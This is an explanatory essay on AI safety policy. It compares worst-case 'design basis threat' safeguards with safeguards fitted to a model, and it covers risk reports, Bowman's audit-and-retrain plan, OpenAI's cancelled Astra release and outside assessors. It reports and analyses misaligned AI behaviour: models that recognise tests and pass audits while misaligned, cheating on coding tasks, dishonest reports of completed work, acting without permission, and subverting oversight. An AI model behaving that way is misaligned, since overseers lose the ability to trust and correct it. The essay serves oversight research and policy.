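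A developer can respond to later findings only if it still controls the model. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model whose weights the company released publicly. On a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know, the model scored 44.8% for honesty when testers judged only its final answers, compared with 87.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meta released it anyway, because it was no better than other open models at tasks related to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

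That is a reasonable argument about catastrophic harm, since a less capable model can do less damage whatever its propensities. But nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them, so the developer of an open model needs a wider margin of safety at release.

### An adversary defined in advance

Nuclear sites have long planned their security around a *design basis threat*, a written description of the attackers, including dishonest employees, that their defences must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets one for the sabotage of power reactors and another for the theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The commission keeps the details secret, but the public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may have automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. About every three years, the commission tests each power plant's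 defences with a mock attack.

The threat also has an upper limit. Plant operators don't have to be able to repel an enemy state, which is the government's job.

This is a bounded worst case, like the list of assumptions the AI company could write for its coding agent, but a regulator sets it rather than the company that pays for the guards. If the AI company treated its list the same way and an agent became more capable than the list assumed, the company would have to stop using the agent until someone had updated the list to describe a more capable agent and built defences to match.

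A design basis threat depends on what the site holds, not on the estimated motives of people nearby. A power plant can't dismiss half its guards because nobody in the area seems hostile. This approach would give Alder and Birch identical safeguards, because the two agents have the same abilities and access.

Model-specific design differs in that it takes evidence about the model's motives into account. This is partly justified because a developer can test its model as often as it likes, whereas a plant operator can't run thousands of tests on the people who might attack the plant. But test results are weakest as evidence about a model that recognises tests, and the defences are mainly meant for that kind of model. The company can reasonably use Alder's record to decide how much to spend on review, but it would be rash to give Alder the password to every server on the strength of that record.

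### Means, motive and opportunity

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers organise their risk reports around means, motive and opportunity, as a detective would when investigating a suspect. The guide covers models that a company uses internally, often before releasing them and with little outside scrutiny.

| | Question | Examples of evidence |
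|---|---|---|
| Means | Could the model do the harm, and do it covertly? | Capability tests, ability to recognise tests |
| Motive | Is it inclined to? | Staged opportunities to misbehave, records of cheating, evidence from inside the model |
| Opportunity | Would its access and safeguards let it? | Permissions, monitoring, results of adversarial testing |

A model needs all three to do deliberate harm, so a convincing argument that it lacks any one of them would be enough to rule such harm out. Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three in case one argument fails. For Alder, the company could argue that the agent shows little sign of a harmful motive and that tight permissions leave it few opportunities. For Birch, the company would have to rely almost entirely on the argument about opportunity.

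An argument from lack of means gets weaker as models improve. An argument from lack of opportunity is strongest when testers regularly attack the safeguards, but a sufficiently capable model may find weaknesses that the testers missed. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect motive to matter most in the long run, although they say it is hard to measure. If they are right, developers will have to rely most on evidence about motive when models are best at recognising tests.

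Under the guide, a report is out of date, and the developer should make a new argument, if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has increased or there has been a serious incident that the developer didn't foresee. The developer has 14 days to submit the update. It also reports every three months in any case, because many small changes can add up to a much riskier system. Fourteen days is reasonable for writing a report, but a coding agent can do thousands of jobs in that time, so the developer should tighten the safeguards before writing it.

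Delaney and colleagues also count serious misalignment in another company's model as evidence, since developers use similar training methods. The developer should explain why it doesn't expect the same in its own model. However, the guide leaves out harm that a model causes through lack of ability, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake, so a company that followed it would need a separate check on ordinary reliability.

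These reports are a step towards *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a good argument that Alder can safely maintain a shopping website doesn't show whether the same model can safely help train its successor.

Outside tests can also provide evidence. For example, an independent institute might find that one model completes a harmful action nobody requested in 30% of simulated runs and another does so in 6%.

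A completion rate combines how often a model tries something with how often it succeeds. Both models may have tried in 30% of runs, with the first succeeding every time and the second only one time in five. So the rates alone don't show that the first model is more inclined to do harm. This matters less for choosing safeguards, because a model that does more harm needs stronger ones whether it tries more often or succeeds more often.

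### Catching misalignment and starting again

The same approach can guide training. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, the researcher Sam Bowman compares alignment to bowling with bumpers along the gutters, which let a badly aimed ball reach the pins. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether an attempt will work, so he would focus on noticing when one fails.

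A developer following his plan would train a model and audit it at several points, using many methods. If an audit found a warning sign, the developer would look for the cause, which might be as simple as a faulty reward in one training environment. The developer would then go back to an earlier point in training, fix the problem and try again, until no warning signs remained. Monitoring after release would act as a second set of bumpers. If the model kept failing in the same way, the developer would have to change the plan.

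Anthropic has done this on a small scale. In testing, it found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and it partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

Bowman, unlike researchers in AI control, wants to find out how misaligned a model is, which would let developers add safeguards more selectively. He doesn't think any single method of doing this is reliable enough, but he expects half a dozen, each done thoroughly, to catch any dangerous misalignment in a system of roughly human-expert ability.

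The weakness of this plan is that repeated attempts can select for a model that passes the audits without being aligned. Suppose each audit misses half of all misaligned models, independently of the others. A misaligned model then passes six audits one time in 64, and two audits one time in four. The developer keeps making new attempts until a model passes every audit:

| Attempts that produce an aligned model | Average number of attempts, with six audits | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned, with six audits | The same, with two audits |
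|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 10% | 9 | 12% | 69% |
| 1% | 39 | 61% | 96% |

If the first 30 attempts fail, the developer has probably learned that its methods rarely produce an aligned model. It should be much more suspicious of a model that passes on the thirty-first attempt than it would have been of one that passed on the first.

If each of the six audits missed only one misaligned model in ten, the 61% would fall to about 0.01%. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of every audit might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, but that with only two or three, a handful of repeats could be too many. The table probably understates the risk, because its figures assume the audits are independent.

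Bowman suggests looking for gaps in the audits by having researchers who know all of them try to build a misaligned model that passes. If they succeed, the audits need improving, but failure is only weak evidence of safety because the researchers can try just a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

Bowman also expects the plan to stop working for systems that reason far better than people, since they might find ways past the audits that no human tester would think of. He accepts that even with less capable systems, responding to a warning sign could mean discarding much of an expensive training run, which a developer in a close race may be unwilling to do.

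### A cancelled release and a rule for training

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it was too ready to continue a task without permission, sometimes with outside tools that might not be safe. OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base, much as Bowman's plan would suggest.

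Neither fault required the model to be a schemer. OpenAI held back a major release because of measured propensities that mostly count as mild misalignment, which is some evidence that a developer will act on such measurements. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model wouldn't have been good for users, so commercial interest and safety both favoured the decision. It would be harder for a developer to withhold a model because of safety tests alone if customers loved it.

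On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a rule for an earlier stage, under which developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to be full safety cases, but calls that an aspiration because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

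*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report by the journalist 卜, describes how this would work. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would start a plan to pause every run that relies on that case.

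According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also tell developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels of test recognition that would block progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

OpenAI soon put part of the proposal into practice. When it resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, it kept them disconnected from the internet. It now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

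In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained how the assumptions change as a model moves towards release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training systems. As a model gets wider access, the protection depends more on its alignment. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined safeguards are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

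So OpenAI starts by designing safeguards for something close to the worst case, then relaxes that assumption as evidence accumulates. This order is sensible, but it gives a model its widest access when OpenAI relies most on having judged the model's alignment correctly.

### Who can check the fit?

A government inspector can check a company's safeguards under rules that treat every agent as hostile by examining Birch's permissions, having testers play the adversary, and counting how often they succeed. If the rules let the company fit its safeguards to the agent, she also has to judge whether the 1,000 tests were realistic, whether Birch recognised them as tests, and whether a schemer really would be three times as likely to produce that record.

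The company could change the answer without falsifying anything. If it decided that a schemer would be only 1.4 times as likely to produce Birch's record, the estimated chance of a schemer would be 2.8%, just below the 3% at which the review breaks even. The inspector might think 1.4 is too low, but she would have no data to prove it.

A company in a hurry has a reason to prefer the lower number. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company wasn't monitoring its new models properly during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story syndicated in DT Next. The employees said the executives told them testing had to move quickly to meet the release date, and that the executives added no further security protocols. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns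 seriously.

Publishing results doesn't solve the problem, because the developer usually writes the report. Ryan Greenblatt has complained that the reports released with new models make the models look better aligned than they are. Meta tested its coding model for power-seeking and resistance to correction. It said it found nothing concerning, but left out the results because it considered the research too immature to interpret. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders can't judge it without the results. The law doesn't yet solve the problem either. Delaney and colleagues note that California's and New York's laws require developers to follow their own plans but set no minimum standard for those plans.

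Developers can still push for a weaker fixed assumption, because someone has to decide how capable the adversary is. This has been a concern even in nuclear security. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for consulting the industry on a new design basis threat before the commission's staff had finished assessing the threat. The auditors thought this made it look as though the commission had considered what plants could afford to defend against, as well as who might attack them. Still, a fixed assumption leaves fewer numbers to argue about, and everyone can see when a regulator changes it.

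The main reply to the objection is that a standard reduces losses only if developers adopt it. Suppose ten developers each face an average loss of 102 units under ordinary safeguards, as in the earlier example. A strict standard would reduce that loss to 30 for each developer that adopts it, but only one does. A standard fitted to each model would reduce the loss to 40, and seven developers adopt it.

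| Standard | Developers that adopt it | Loss each one avoids | Total loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 72 | 72 |
| Fitted, applied honestly | 7 | 62 | 434 |
| Fitted, with convenient estimates | 7 | 7 | 49 |

If developers apply the fitted standard honestly, it does far better than the strict one, which would need seven adopters to beat it. But if developers choose convenient estimates and each avoids only 7 units, the fitted standard does worse than the strict one would with a single adopter.

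The reply gained some support in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew a strict commitment because its competitors might not match it. It is much weaker against a legal requirement, which developers can't simply decline to adopt. A strict standard can also help research even if few companies would accept it as a rule. Buck Shlegeris later argued in a piece for Redwood Research that most of the risk from misalignment lies outside the full worst case, but that about half of AI control research should still assume that case.

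Outside assessors could make a fitted standard harder to bend. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The inspector would struggle to judge claims like these from a published report.

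The assessors' independence has limits. thezvi points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
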